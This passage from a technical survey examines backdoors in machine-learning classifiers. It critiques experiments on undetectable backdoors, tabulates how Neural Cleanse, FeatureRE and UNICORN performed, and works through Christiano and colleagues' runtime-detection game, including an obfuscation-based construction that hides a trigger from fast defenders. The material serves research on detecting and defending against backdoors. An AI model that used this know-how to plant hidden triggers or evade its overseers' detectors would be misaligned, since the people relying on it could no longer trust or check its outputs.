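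The backdoor works on all three architectures, though not equally well. On traffic signs, the success rate varied by more than 20 percentage points from run to run.

### The tested backdoors are stronger than the theorem allows

The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the claim of undetectability. If the theorem applied meaningfully at these sizes, clean and backdoored copies should score about the same. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, clean copies varied by about 0.3 points between runs, while backdoored copies scored 9.1 points lower on average. A client who knew what accuracy to expect would catch most of the backdoored copies. The loss is much smaller for the Vision Transformer.

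The settings in the paper's appendix support the same conclusion. The theorem requires $\theta$ to grow more slowly than $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer, $k$ is the number of non-zero coordinates in $s$ and $t$ is the number of altered units. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, this expression is about 17, but the experiments used values of $\theta$ from about 9,000 to 26,000. The paper notes that the ratio of $\theta$ to $k$ did not increase systematically with layer size, which is compatible with a condition on growth. But a growth condition guarantees nothing about a particular network, and exceeding the expression by a factor of 500 or more matters in practice.

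An inspector with the original ResNet-18 weights could subtract them from the weights under inspection, divide the 5,120 differences by $\tau$ and add up their squares. Noise alone would give a total of about 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 100. With the weakest backdoor tested, the total would average more than 90,000. Someone who had the original weights could simply use them, but the theorem is supposed to cover this inspector, and it does not protect backdoors of the tested sizes. The paper reports no success rates for backdoors weak enough to fall below the threshold.

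The secret direction used in the experiments was also less secret than the theorem requires. Sparse PCA is hard when the direction is random, but the attacker derived this one from the network's response to the trigger, which made the attack stronger. The paper argues that different runs produce different directions. However, an inspector could do the same kind of run, and nobody has shown that the resulting guesses at the secret direction would be useless.

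Three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, still did poorly. Each tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model and checks whether it looks suspicious. The tests used ten backdoored and ten clean models for each combination of network and dataset, 90 of each kind in total.

| Detector | Backdoored copies flagged, of 90 | Clean copies flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
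| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

The paper summarises these results as an average advantage of 0.12, close to the zero it gives as the expected result of guessing. But the average ignores the direction of each difference, so guessing would usually score above zero. With ten models of each kind, tossing a coin for each model would score about 0.18. The totals are more informative. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE found nothing, while UNICORN flagged nearly twice as many backdoored copies as clean ones, which suggests a weak signal. None of these detectors was designed for this attack, so their failure is little evidence of how well a detector designed for it would work.

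### Whether noisy copies are a fair comparison

Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce weights with this added noise. The noisy copies are a fair comparison for a detector that must never reject a clean model, but a bank has different needs. If honest suppliers don't add noise to finished networks, the bank can reject every network that contains it without turning away an honest supplier's work, and a test for noise would catch the backdoor without finding the secret direction. The theorem does not establish whether such a test exists. Trained weights are irregular enough that a little extra noise may be hard to notice, but that would need a separate proof.

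Like the obfuscation result, the theorem therefore applies most directly where honest suppliers already take the extra step it requires. Here that step is adding noise, which at least takes little computation and leaves a working network that the client can read and run.

### Comparing with ordinary trained weights

Eggen and colleagues still compare a backdoored network with one that came straight from training, which is the comparison a client would care about. They start from the premise that any network distinguishing two classes, such as deer and horses, must represent them differently in its latent space, the space of its internal activations. Some direction in that space therefore leads from one class to the other. Their attack strengthens such a direction in the last layer, so that a trigger can more reliably make the network classify an image of a deer as a horse.

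The team acknowledges that the 2022 proof does not apply here. The distribution of the original weights is unknown, and the direction isn't random, so an inspector can estimate it. The team conjectures that for some settings no practical test can identify the backdoor with useful reliability, even if the inspector knows the direction and how much the attacker strengthened it. The conjecture assumes that the inspector can't train clean networks for comparison. The bank may be unable to train them, but a regulator or a rival supplier could.

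The argument for the conjecture is that a spectral test would raise false alarms on trained networks. The test looks for directions with more variance than pure noise could produce, and directions that represent real features of the data also have this excess variance. This is a reason to expect one standard test to fail, but not every efficient test. The team also can't yet say how weak the change has to be.

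The experiments used ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples). Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, triggers succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to 9 percentage points for ResNet-18 and up to 3 for the Vision Transformer. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases, but it searches for triggers, so this result doesn't test the conjecture about weights.

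Many of the triggers depended little on the backdoor. In 9 of the 16 cases, the same altered images also worked on the clean network more than half the time. For cars that the attacker wanted the Vision Transformer to classify as trucks, the success rate was 91% on the clean network and 95% on the backdoored one. In contrast, the clean Vision Transformer never classified one type of blood cell as the target type, while the backdoored one did so 89% of the time. These comparisons may overstate the backdoor's effect, because the team designed the triggers on the backdoored networks. Triggers designed for the clean network might have worked better on it.

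The team concludes that such channels exist in every trained network and that an attacker only needs to identify them. If so, an outsider with the weights and some sample images can look for them too, and Snoogle gains little advantage from its secret. The attack then resembles a way of making a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples in general, without the exclusive key that makes a backdoor valuable.

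The case for undetectable backdoors in a network straight from training, with no obfuscation or added noise, rests on a conjecture and the failure of particular detectors. Researchers had this kind of evidence before 2022, and a better detector could overturn it.

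## Can a defender recognise the trigger when it arrives?

The detectors described so far examine a model on its own. Christiano and colleagues study runtime detection, in which a defender with white-box access to the model checks each input as it arrives. A bank with a reliable method could check every loan application sent to Snoogle's classifier and refuse to act on any that the method flagged.

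### The game

The game starts from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all the classifiers that one network architecture can compute. ARC suggests treating a model with longer outputs as one that the defender reads a bit at a time. Play goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
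2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ gives the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker looks at $x^*$ and picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The backdoored function must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*).$$

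The backdoored function $f^*$ may differ from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the trigger must be one of them. If the attacker breaks either rule, the defender wins whenever the coin toss selects $f^*$. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

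The defender has no trusted copy of $f$, but can draw as many random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ as needed and run the delivered function on them.

Unlike Snoogle in the earlier sections, this attacker has no key for turning other inputs into triggers, but can design $f^*$ around a single trigger. That trigger is an ordinary draw from $\mathcal{D}$, so a defender cannot recognise it from the input alone. The attacker also chooses the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* points out that an attacker who can only corrupt training labels never does this.

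### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would in general be impossible. The attacker would find two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender could not tell which function was the original. Christiano and colleagues show that defence can fail even with a random trigger if the attacker sees it before choosing $f$.

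Their example uses indicator functions. The function $\mathbb{1}_a$ returns 1 on the single input $a$ and 0 on everything else, like a classifier that approves exactly one application. Let the inputs be strings of 20 bits, about a million in all, each equally likely. An attacker who already knows $x^*$ can set $f = \mathbb{1}_{x^*}$ and $f^* = \mathbb{1}_b$ for some other random string $b$. The two functions differ only on $x^*$ and $b$, or about two inputs in a million. The defender then receives one of two things:

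- the original $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$ with a fresh random input, or
- the backdoored $\mathbb{1}_b$ with the input $x^*$.

Either way, the defender sees the indicator function of one random string and a second, unrelated random string, so no method can do better than guessing. The attacker has in effect put the exceptional behaviour into the "original" function and removed it from the backdoored one.

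When the game is played in the correct order, the attacker must commit to some $f = \mathbb{1}_a$ before the trigger $x^*$ is known. The trigger is almost certainly not $a$, so $f(x^*) = 0$ and the backdoored function must return 1 on $x^*$. The only such indicator function is $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input, and will be wrong in about one game in a million.

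The same example shows how much seeing the input helps. If the attacker picks $a$ at random, the original and backdoored functions are both indicators of a random string, so an auditor who saw only the function could not tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The clerk also has the input and can almost always tell them apart.

### How rare the changed answers must be

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The class of classifiers that approve every income above some cut-off has VC dimension 1. These classifiers can approve or refuse any single income, but given two incomes, none can approve the lower and refuse the higher. The class of lookup tables with 1,000 independent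 entries has VC dimension 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence lies between two bounds:

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - 15d\varepsilon\right) \;\le\; \text{best confidence} \;\le\; \max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right).$$

Confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $1/d$. The table shows the bounds for a class of VC dimension 1,000 and the number of examples the defender learns from at a time.

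| Share of answers changed ($\varepsilon$) | Examples per sample | Defender can win at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 2,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 200,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 2,000 | 50% | 95% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 200 | 50% | 50% |

At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the lower bound on the defender's success rate is no better than a coin toss. The upper bound is 95%, so a good defence might still exist, but the proof doesn't provide one. The theorem leaves a gap of about a factor of 30 between the two bounds on the failure rate.

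A backdoor that changes fewer answers is harder to detect statically, because random tests are less likely to hit a changed one, but easier to detect at runtime. If a function differs from $f$ on only a few inputs, those inputs are exceptions to its usual behaviour, and a defender who can work out what a more regular function would output can notice when one arrives.

### How the attacker reaches the limit

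The upper bound comes from an attacker who uses part of the class as a lookup table. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way. The attacker gives $d-1 $ of these inputs probability $\varepsilon$ each and the last one, the "safe" input, the remaining probability.

 

The attacker then assigns the $d-1$ inputs random labels, and labels the safe input 0.

If the trigger is one of the $d-1$ inputs, the attacker flips only its label. The new function is still in the class and differs from the old one on exactly a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The labels were random to begin with, so they are still random after the flip. The defender sees a random table and a random input whether or not the attacker flipped a label, and so can only guess. If the trigger is the safe input, the attacker has no allowed change to make, and the defender wins by accepting.

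With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the trigger is one of the 999 inputs about 10% of the time. The defender loses half of those games, which gives the limit of 95%. This defence fails because the label of one entry in a random table gives no information about the others, so more computing power would not help.

### How the defender wins

The defender tries to predict what the original function would have returned on the given input, then compares the prediction with what the delivered function returns. On an honest model the two should match, and on a trigger they should differ. ARC calls the method "distillation plus ensembling":

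1. Draw a sample of random inputs and label them by running the delivered function.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the label of the given input from this sample.
3. Repeat with many independent samples.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions disagree with the delivered function.

The learner comes from a 1994 paper by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. It takes the sampled inputs together with the given one, $m$ inputs in all, and lists every way the class can label them. It then draws an edge between any two labellings that differ on exactly one input. This graph is useful because, as *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches, every edge can be given an arrow so that at most $d$ arrows leave any labelling. The sample's labels match either one labelling or two that differ only on the given input. If two match, the learner follows the arrow between them.

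To see how often this fails, suppose that all $m$ labels are known and someone hides one at random. The learner gets the hidden label wrong only if the corresponding arrow leads away from the true labelling. At most $d$ arrows do, so the error rate is at most $d/m$. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the graph with functions that return 1 on at most one input. If every arrow points towards the all-zero labelling, the learner predicts 0 for an unseen input after a sample of zeros. It errs only if the hidden input is the one labelled 1, which happens with probability $1/m$.

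The figure $d/m$ is an average over samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues construct versions of the learner that stay within it but, on roughly one sample in $m$, get a constant fraction of all inputs wrong. That would matter to someone who had to rely on a single sample, but it does little harm in this game because the defender takes a vote over many.

A larger sample makes the learner more accurate but is more likely to include an input on which the backdoored function differs from the original. The proof sets the sample size $m$ to about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, so that each sample has at most a one in five chance of including such an input. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs.

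A one in five chance of contamination would be too high for a single prediction, but voting reduces the risk of error. The vote can go wrong on a trigger only if at least a quarter of the samples are contaminated, or if the learner fails on at least a quarter of them for other reasons. With $r$ samples, the chance that at least a quarter are contaminated is at most $e^{-r/200}$, which is below 1 in 20,000 for 2,000 samples.

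Voting doesn't remove the learner's own errors in the same way, because every vote is on the same input. If that input is hard to predict, most of the votes may be wrong at once. The proof bounds the chance of this by $4d/m$ on a trigger and by $2d/m$ on an ordinary input, where contamination can't occur. In the example these bounds are 2% and 1%. They average to a 1.5% failure rate, which gives the table's figure of 98.5%.

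This step relies on the trigger being random. The attacker fixed $f$ before $x^*$ was drawn, so predicting $f(x^*)$ from uncontaminated examples is an ordinary learning problem with a random test input. An attacker who chose the trigger could pick an input on which the learner usually fails, and the bound of $d/m$ would no longer apply.

### The same method against poisoned data

The voting method comes from research on a different attack. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who can replace a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples to cause an error on one chosen test input. One of its examples is a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training data. The defence splits the data into small parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable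 error is proportional to $d\eta$, which matches the backdoor result with $\eta$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

The backdoor defender has the function itself, so it can label fresh inputs for every vote, while a learner with poisoned data has to divide up a fixed set. But in the example, 2,000 samples of 200,000 applications each come to 400 million applications, and the game assumes that the defender can obtain them without effort.

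Both results also assume that some function in the class fits the uncorrupted data perfectly. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this assumption, the best achievable error in the poisoning result, beyond that of the best function in the class, rises to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, it rises from 0.1% to about 3%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The backdoor game avoids this problem by requiring $f$ to belong to $\mathcal{F}$. A bank that learned with a simpler class than Snoogle's to save effort might have a similar problem, though that would need its own proof.

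### What the bound means for a real network

ARC describes a neural network's VC dimension as similar to its number of parameters. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) is more exact for networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. It shows that a network of practical shape with $W$ weights and $L$ layers has a VC dimension of order $WL\log W$. Ignoring constants, that is about 3 billion for a network with 10 million weights and 20 layers. For a network of that size, the defender's bound is better than guessing only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 100 billion, and each vote requires some 20 billion examples.

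A backdoor locked with a 128-bit password changes far fewer answers than that, so the condition on $\varepsilon$ is not necessarily hard to meet. The number of examples is a greater obstacle, but VC dimension describes the worst case over all distributions and all functions in the class. Trained networks usually learn from far fewer examples than it suggests, and ARC notes that the defence would also benefit from this because it works by learning.

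A 1% failure rate on ordinary inputs is also a bigger problem in a bank than in the game, where half of all rounds involve a trigger. If one application in a million were a trigger, a clerk using this method would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The alarms would be useful only if $d\varepsilon$ were far smaller than in the example.

The learner also takes exponential time, because it must search for a suitable set of arrows on an enormous graph. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the paper, calls unlimited computing power an unrealistic assumption in a talk on the work, but says that techniques needing less computation can sometimes approximate an algorithm that needs a lot. The answer is different for a defender limited to polynomial time.

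### Averaging over nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues give a second defence, in which the defender picks a random function that behaves much like the delivered one and checks whether the two agree on the given input. This defence doesn't involve learning a new function from examples.

Write $|h - f'|$ for the fraction of inputs on which a function $h$ differs from the delivered function $f'$. The defender starts with a prior $P$, which assigns a weight to every function in the class, and draws $h$ with probability

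$$Q_{f'}(h) \;\propto\; P(h)\,e^{-m|h - f'|}.$$

The more a function $h$ differs from $f'$, the less likely it is to be drawn, and $m$ controls how quickly that probability falls. The parameter $m$ acts like a sample size, since $e^{-m|h-f'|}$ is roughly the chance that $h$ and $f'$ agree on $m$ random inputs. The defender accepts the given input if $h$ and $f'$ agree on it and rejects it otherwise.

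The indicator functions show why this works. Suppose that the delivered function is the backdoored $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$ on 20-bit strings, that every function has the same prior weight, and that $m$ is about 500,000. Every other indicator function differs from $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$ on only two inputs, so it still has about 37% of the weight of $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$. There are more than a million of these, so the defender almost certainly draws one of them. It returns 0 on $x^*$ but the delivered function returns 1, so the defender rejects.

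In general, the proof compares the functions near $f^*$ with those near $f$. The two centres are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so moving from one to the other changes the probability of drawing any given function by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$. This holds whatever $f^*$ the attacker picks. The trigger is random with respect to $f$, so functions near $f$ usually give the right answer on it, and functions near $f^*$ can't do much worse:

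$$\Pr[\text{defender fails}] \;\le\; e^{2m\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q_f}|h - f|.$$

A larger $m$ keeps $h$ closer to $f$, which reduces the second factor but increases the first. With $m = 1/\varepsilon$ and a suitable prior, the failure rate is of order $d\varepsilon\log\frac{1}{d\varepsilon}$ for every $f$ the attacker might choose. This is worse than the voting method's rate by a logarithmic factor, about 7 in the running example. One suitable prior comes from drawing $m$ random inputs, picking at random one of the labellings the class allows for them, and taking any function that fits it. Christiano and colleagues prove that no choice of prior removes the logarithm from this argument.

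### When the attacker doesn't choose the original function

So far the attacker has chosen both $f$ and $f^*$. This is pessimistic for the bank, since the honest classifier would normally come from data and a training method. The averaging method also has a guarantee when $f$ is drawn at random from a distribution $P$ that the defender knows, though the attacker still chooses $f^*$ after seeing the trigger.

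Using $P$ as the prior, the defender can bound the average distance between $h$ and $f$ by $H/m$, where $H$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the labels that a random function from $P$ gives to $m$ random inputs. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Chornomaz and colleagues also use, limits the number of possible labellings to $(em/d)^d$, so the entropy is at most $d(1 + \ln\frac{m}{d})$. For $d = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $m = 500{,}000$, this gives $H \le 7{,}215$ and a failure rate of at most about 4%.

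That is no improvement on the voting method's 1.5%, but it assumes that the labels are as unpredictable as the class allows. If honest training mostly produces simple functions, $H$ could be much smaller. At $H = 50$ the bound would be about 0.03%, below the 0.05% failure rate that an attacker who chose $f$ could always force. In that case, the VC dimension matters less than how much honest models vary.

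The defender has to know $P$, but it is unknown for trained networks. A prior that gives too little weight to the functions honest suppliers produce weakens the guarantee. The defender can check for this in a particular case by drawing functions near the delivered one and measuring how often they disagree with it on random inputs. If they rarely disagree, the corresponding rate for the unknown original must also be low, provided $m\varepsilon$ is small.

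Christiano and colleagues expect averaging to be more practical than voting, because it needs only one draw and doesn't require the defender to train a network from scratch. They suggest approximating the draw by adding Gaussian noise to the delivered model's weights. The proof doesn't cover this approximation, because it defines distance by behaviour, and two networks that behave almost identically can have very different weights. An attacker could look for a version of $f^*$ whose backdoor survives small changes to the weights. If they found one, the noisy copies would repeat the wrong answer and the defender would accept it.

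## When is fast defence possible, and when does obfuscation rule it out?

The voting defence relies on a learner that searches an exponentially large graph, so it is too slow for a bank to run on every loan application. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study the game with a defender who must finish in polynomial time.

They call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial $p$ and a method that wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

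$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{p(n, 1/\delta)},$$

and that runs in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of bits in an input, and $\varepsilon$ is still the largest share of answers that the attacker may change. Without a limit on $\varepsilon$, almost no class would qualify, because even a defender with unlimited computing power fails when the backdoor changes too many answers. The defender may require $\varepsilon$ to be below $1/n^{10}$, for example, but not below $2^{-n}$.

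### Fast learning gives fast defence

A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random labelled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. The user chooses an error rate and a failure probability, and the algorithm must return a predictor that stays within that error rate, with at most the chosen probability of failure. The predictor doesn't have to belong to the class, but it must run quickly. Linear scorecards, which add up weighted facts about an applicant and compare the total with a cut-off, are efficiently PAC learnable.

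Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof replaces the slow learner in the voting defence with the fast one. The defender sets the learner's error rate and failure probability to $\delta/12$ each, so the learner's prediction on a fresh random input is wrong with probability at most $\delta/6$. The defender then takes slightly more than $200\ln(1/\delta)$ votes.

On an honest model, the vote goes wrong with probability at most $2 \times \delta/6 = \delta/3$. On a trigger, the learner's own errors contribute at most $4 \times \delta/6 = 2\delta/3$, and samples that contain a changed answer contribute less than $\delta$. The two cases are equally likely, so the defender loses with probability below

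$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{\delta}{3} + \tfrac{2\delta}{3} + \delta\right) = \delta.$$

For $\delta = 1\%$, the defender runs the learner 922 times with an error rate of about 0.08%. If the learner needs a million examples to be that accurate, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, because above that too many of the samples would contain a changed answer. A fast learner may need many more examples than a slow one, in which case the defence covers only backdoors that change fewer answers.

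### Defence without learning

A class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation that gives every program a random oracle. This is a shared table of random bits that any program can look up. Christiano and colleagues take the functions

$$f_K(x) = R(K, x),$$

where $R$ is the oracle and $K$ is an $n$-bit key. With $n = 20$, there are about a million functions, each with a million random answers.

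A fast learner fails on this class because it can predict new answers only by finding $K$, and it can find $K$ from the examples only by trying the keys one by one. But the defender can accept every time, because any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ that is close enough to $f$. With $n = 20$ there are about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs of functions, and even the closest pair almost certainly differs on more than 49% of inputs.

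The attacker also chooses the distribution of inputs, but gains nothing by putting most of the probability on a few inputs where two functions happen to agree. The trigger would then usually be one of those few inputs, and the attacker is not allowed to change the answer on an input with probability above $\varepsilon$.

The example is contrived, partly because the defender wins only because the attacker has no legal move. Christiano and colleagues fix this by expanding the class so that each function's answer can be overridden on any one input. If all inputs are equally likely, the attacker can now always override the answer on $x^*$. The defender reads the function's description and checks whether the given input is the overridden one. The new class is just as hard to learn, so the defender wins without learning it.

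The random oracle is harder to remove. A program could carry a fixed random table instead, but with $n = 20$ the table would take $2^{40}$ bits, about 137 gigabytes, and adding 1 to $n$ would quadruple its size. The natural replacement is a pseudorandom function, a short keyed program whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, some class of quickly computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

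The paper gives no proof. Pseudorandomness guarantees that the function for a random key looks random, but it guarantees little about how the functions for two related keys compare. A pseudorandom function could still have pairs of keys whose functions differ on only one input, and the attacker could use such a pair.

### Puncturing a pseudorandom function

The main negative result is that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) exist. ARC describes these circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

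The attack uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The holder of a key $K$ can pick an input $z$ and produce a punctured key, written $K\{z\}$. The definition in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Null Quantum Circuits and Applications* (2021) has two requirements:

- The punctured key gives the same answers as $K$ on every input except $z$.
- An efficient algorithm that holds $K\{z\}$ can't tell the original answer on $z$ from a random one.

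A standard construction of pseudorandom functions, with a small change, meets both. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, as *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2021) notes. It uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches one seed into two. The key $K$ is the seed at the top of a tree, and the generator turns each seed into a left and a right seed on the level below. The input's bits give the path down the tree, left for 0 and right for 1, and the seed at the end of the path gives the output.

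To puncture the key at $z$, its holder withholds every seed on the route to $z$ and reveals the seed next to each of them. For example, if the inputs have three bits and $z = 101$, the punctured key consists of the seeds at positions 0, 11 and 100. The seed at 0 gives the answers for the four inputs that begin with 0, the seed at 11 gives those for 110 and 111, and the seed at 100 gives the answer for 100. Only the answer for 101 is missing, and it looks random because it comes from a part of the tree that the punctured key doesn't reveal. For 128-bit inputs, a punctured key contains 128 seeds.

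Anyone who sees these seeds can work out where the gap is, so the attacker needs the obfuscator to hide the gap. ARC suggests that a private puncturable function, whose punctured key hides the gap, might also be enough for the attack.

### The attack on general circuits

Let $C_K$ be a circuit that computes a puncturable pseudorandom function with key $K$ and a one-bit answer. The attacker makes all inputs equally likely, picks $K$ at random and chooses the original function

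$$f = i\mathcal{O}(C_K).$$

After seeing the trigger $x^*$, the attacker punctures the key there and builds

$$f^* = i\mathcal{O}\left(x \mapsto \begin{cases} C_{K\{x^*\}}(x) & \text{if } x \ne x^* \\ 1 - C_K(x^*) & \text{if } x = x^*\end{cases}\right).$$

The attacker computes the punctured key and the bit $1 - C_K(x^*)$ in advance and stores both in the circuit, which doesn't contain $K$. The functions $f$ and $f^*$ differ on one input out of $2^n$, so $\varepsilon = 2^{-n}$. This is below any limit an efficient defender may set.

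The proof that no fast defender can win uses a third function, which neither player ever builds. It has the same form as $f^*$ but returns the correct answer on the trigger:

$$\tilde f = i\mathcal{O}\left(x \mapsto \begin{cases} C_{K\{x^*\}}(x) & \text{if } x \ne x^* \\ C_K(x^*) & \text{if } x = x^*\end{cases}\right).$$

Three links connect the two pairs that the defender has to tell apart:

$$(f, x) \;\equiv\; (f, x^*) \;\approx\; (\tilde f, x^*) \;\approx\; (f^*, x^*).$$

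**From $(f, x)$ to $(f, x^*)$.** The attacker fixes $f$ before $x^*$ is drawn, so $x$ and $x^*$ are both uniformly random inputs independent of $f$, and the two pairs have exactly the same distribution.

**From $(f, x^*)$ to $(\tilde f, x^*)$.** The circuits inside $f$ and $\tilde f$ give the same answer on every input, because the punctured key agrees with $K$ everywhere except at $x^*$, where $\tilde f$ returns the stored correct answer. So if the attacker pads $C_K$ with idle gates until the circuits are the same size, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated forms apart. This holds even though the defender knows $x^*$, the input that one circuit treats specially. The definition of iO in *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) lets whoever supplies the two circuits pass side information, here $x^*$,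 to the algorithm that tries to tell them apart.

**From $(\tilde f, x^*)$ to $(f^*, x^*)$.** The circuits for $\tilde f$ and $f^*$ differ in one stored bit. Suppose a fast defender could tell them apart. An analyst who has $x^*$, the punctured key and a bit that is either $C_K(x^*)$ or random could then store the bit in the circuit, obfuscate the circuit and pass the result to the defender. The correct bit always produces $\tilde f$, while a random bit produces $\tilde f$ half the time and $f^*$ half the time. The analyst could therefore tell the correct bit from a random one with half the defender's advantage, which the second requirement on punctured keys rules out.

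Each link adds at most a negligible advantage, so a polynomial-time defender wins with probability at most negligibly above one half.

### How much the defender's limits matter

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game. With 128-bit inputs, the voting defence loses with probability below $10^{-17}$ even if the class has a VC dimension of $10^{20}$. A simpler method is to try every key until one gives a circuit that matches the delivered function on all inputs, or all but one, and then check whether the two agree on the given input.

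A fast defender who had the unpunctured key $K$ could skip the search. They could compute $C_K$ on the given input and compare the result with the delivered function's output to tell whether the input triggers the backdoor. A record of how the attacker built the circuit would therefore expose the backdoor, even though the finished circuit hides it.

*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives another way round the time limit. In its version of the game, all inputs are equally likely, and a polynomial-time defender can question an AI that has unlimited computing power but may lie. The defender can also query the original function for a while before the model goes into use. The defence works as follows:

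1. Query the original function on $n^3$ random inputs.
2. Consider the set $B$ of all functions in the class that match those answers, and have the AI prove how many functions $B$ contains.
3. For each new input, have the AI prove that more than 99% of the functions in $B$ agree with the delivered model. If it can't, flag the input.

The AI gives interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power checks a claim by asking random questions that a prover making a false claim would almost certainly fail. Nearly all the functions in $B$ are close to the original, so on a random trigger the AI would have to prove something false. For large enough $n$, the defence works for every class of functions with circuits of a fixed polynomial size.

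Access to the original function would not by itself defeat the attack on circuits. The punctured key already gives the correct answer to every query except $x^*$, and the defender is very unlikely to query $x^*$ before seeing it. Defeating the attack depends on the AI's computing power, and the post acknowledges that the computations would be extremely hard.

The impossibility theorem also requires the attacker to choose an original function whose honest answers no fast algorithm can predict. A loan classifier is unlikely to be that hard to predict. If the bank could learn to predict an honest model's answers 99.9% of the time, it could usually predict the correct answer on a random trigger too. By the earlier calculation, voting would then fail only about 0.3% of the time, provided the backdoor changed few enough answers. Obfuscation can therefore protect this kind of backdoor only if the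 honest model is hard to learn.

### Why small decision trees cannot hide a trigger

The attack needs a class rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. Polynomial-size decision trees are an example of a simpler class. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines what the tree does next. It stops at a leaf, which holds the tree's output. The size of the tree is its number of leaves.

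If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can reject an input when the tree checks too many different bits on it. The number of different bits checked is called the depth of the leaf. This rule works because a change that affects very few inputs requires conditions on many bits.

To see this, consider all the inputs that reach the same leaf as $x^*$ in $f$ and also the same leaf as $x^*$ in $f^*$. The two trees disagree on $x^*$, so they disagree on all of these inputs, which can therefore make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. To be in this set, an input only has to match $x^*$ on the bits that the two trees check. This gives

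$$2^{-(\text{depth in } f \,+\, \text{depth in } f^*)} \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Take trees with at most 1,000 leaves, $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$, and a rule that rejects at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth with probability at most $2^{-20}$. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so an honest tree triggers a false alarm with probability at most

$$\frac{1{,}000}{2^{20}} \approx 0.095\%.$$

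The trigger's depths in $f$ and $f^*$ must add up to at least 40. The trigger is a random input with respect to $f$, so its depth in $f$ is at most 19, except with the same 0.095% probability. Its depth in $f^*$ is then at least 21, so the defender rejects it. The defender therefore loses fewer than one game in 1,000.

Snoogle faces the same problem when editing a tree by hand. Suppose about one in 1,000 inputs, including an applicant's, reach a particular leaf after 10 questions. To change the answer for only a $2^{-40}$ fraction of inputs, Snoogle must add 30 more questions below that leaf, and the defender can see the long path. An obfuscated circuit can check for a single input without such a visible sign.

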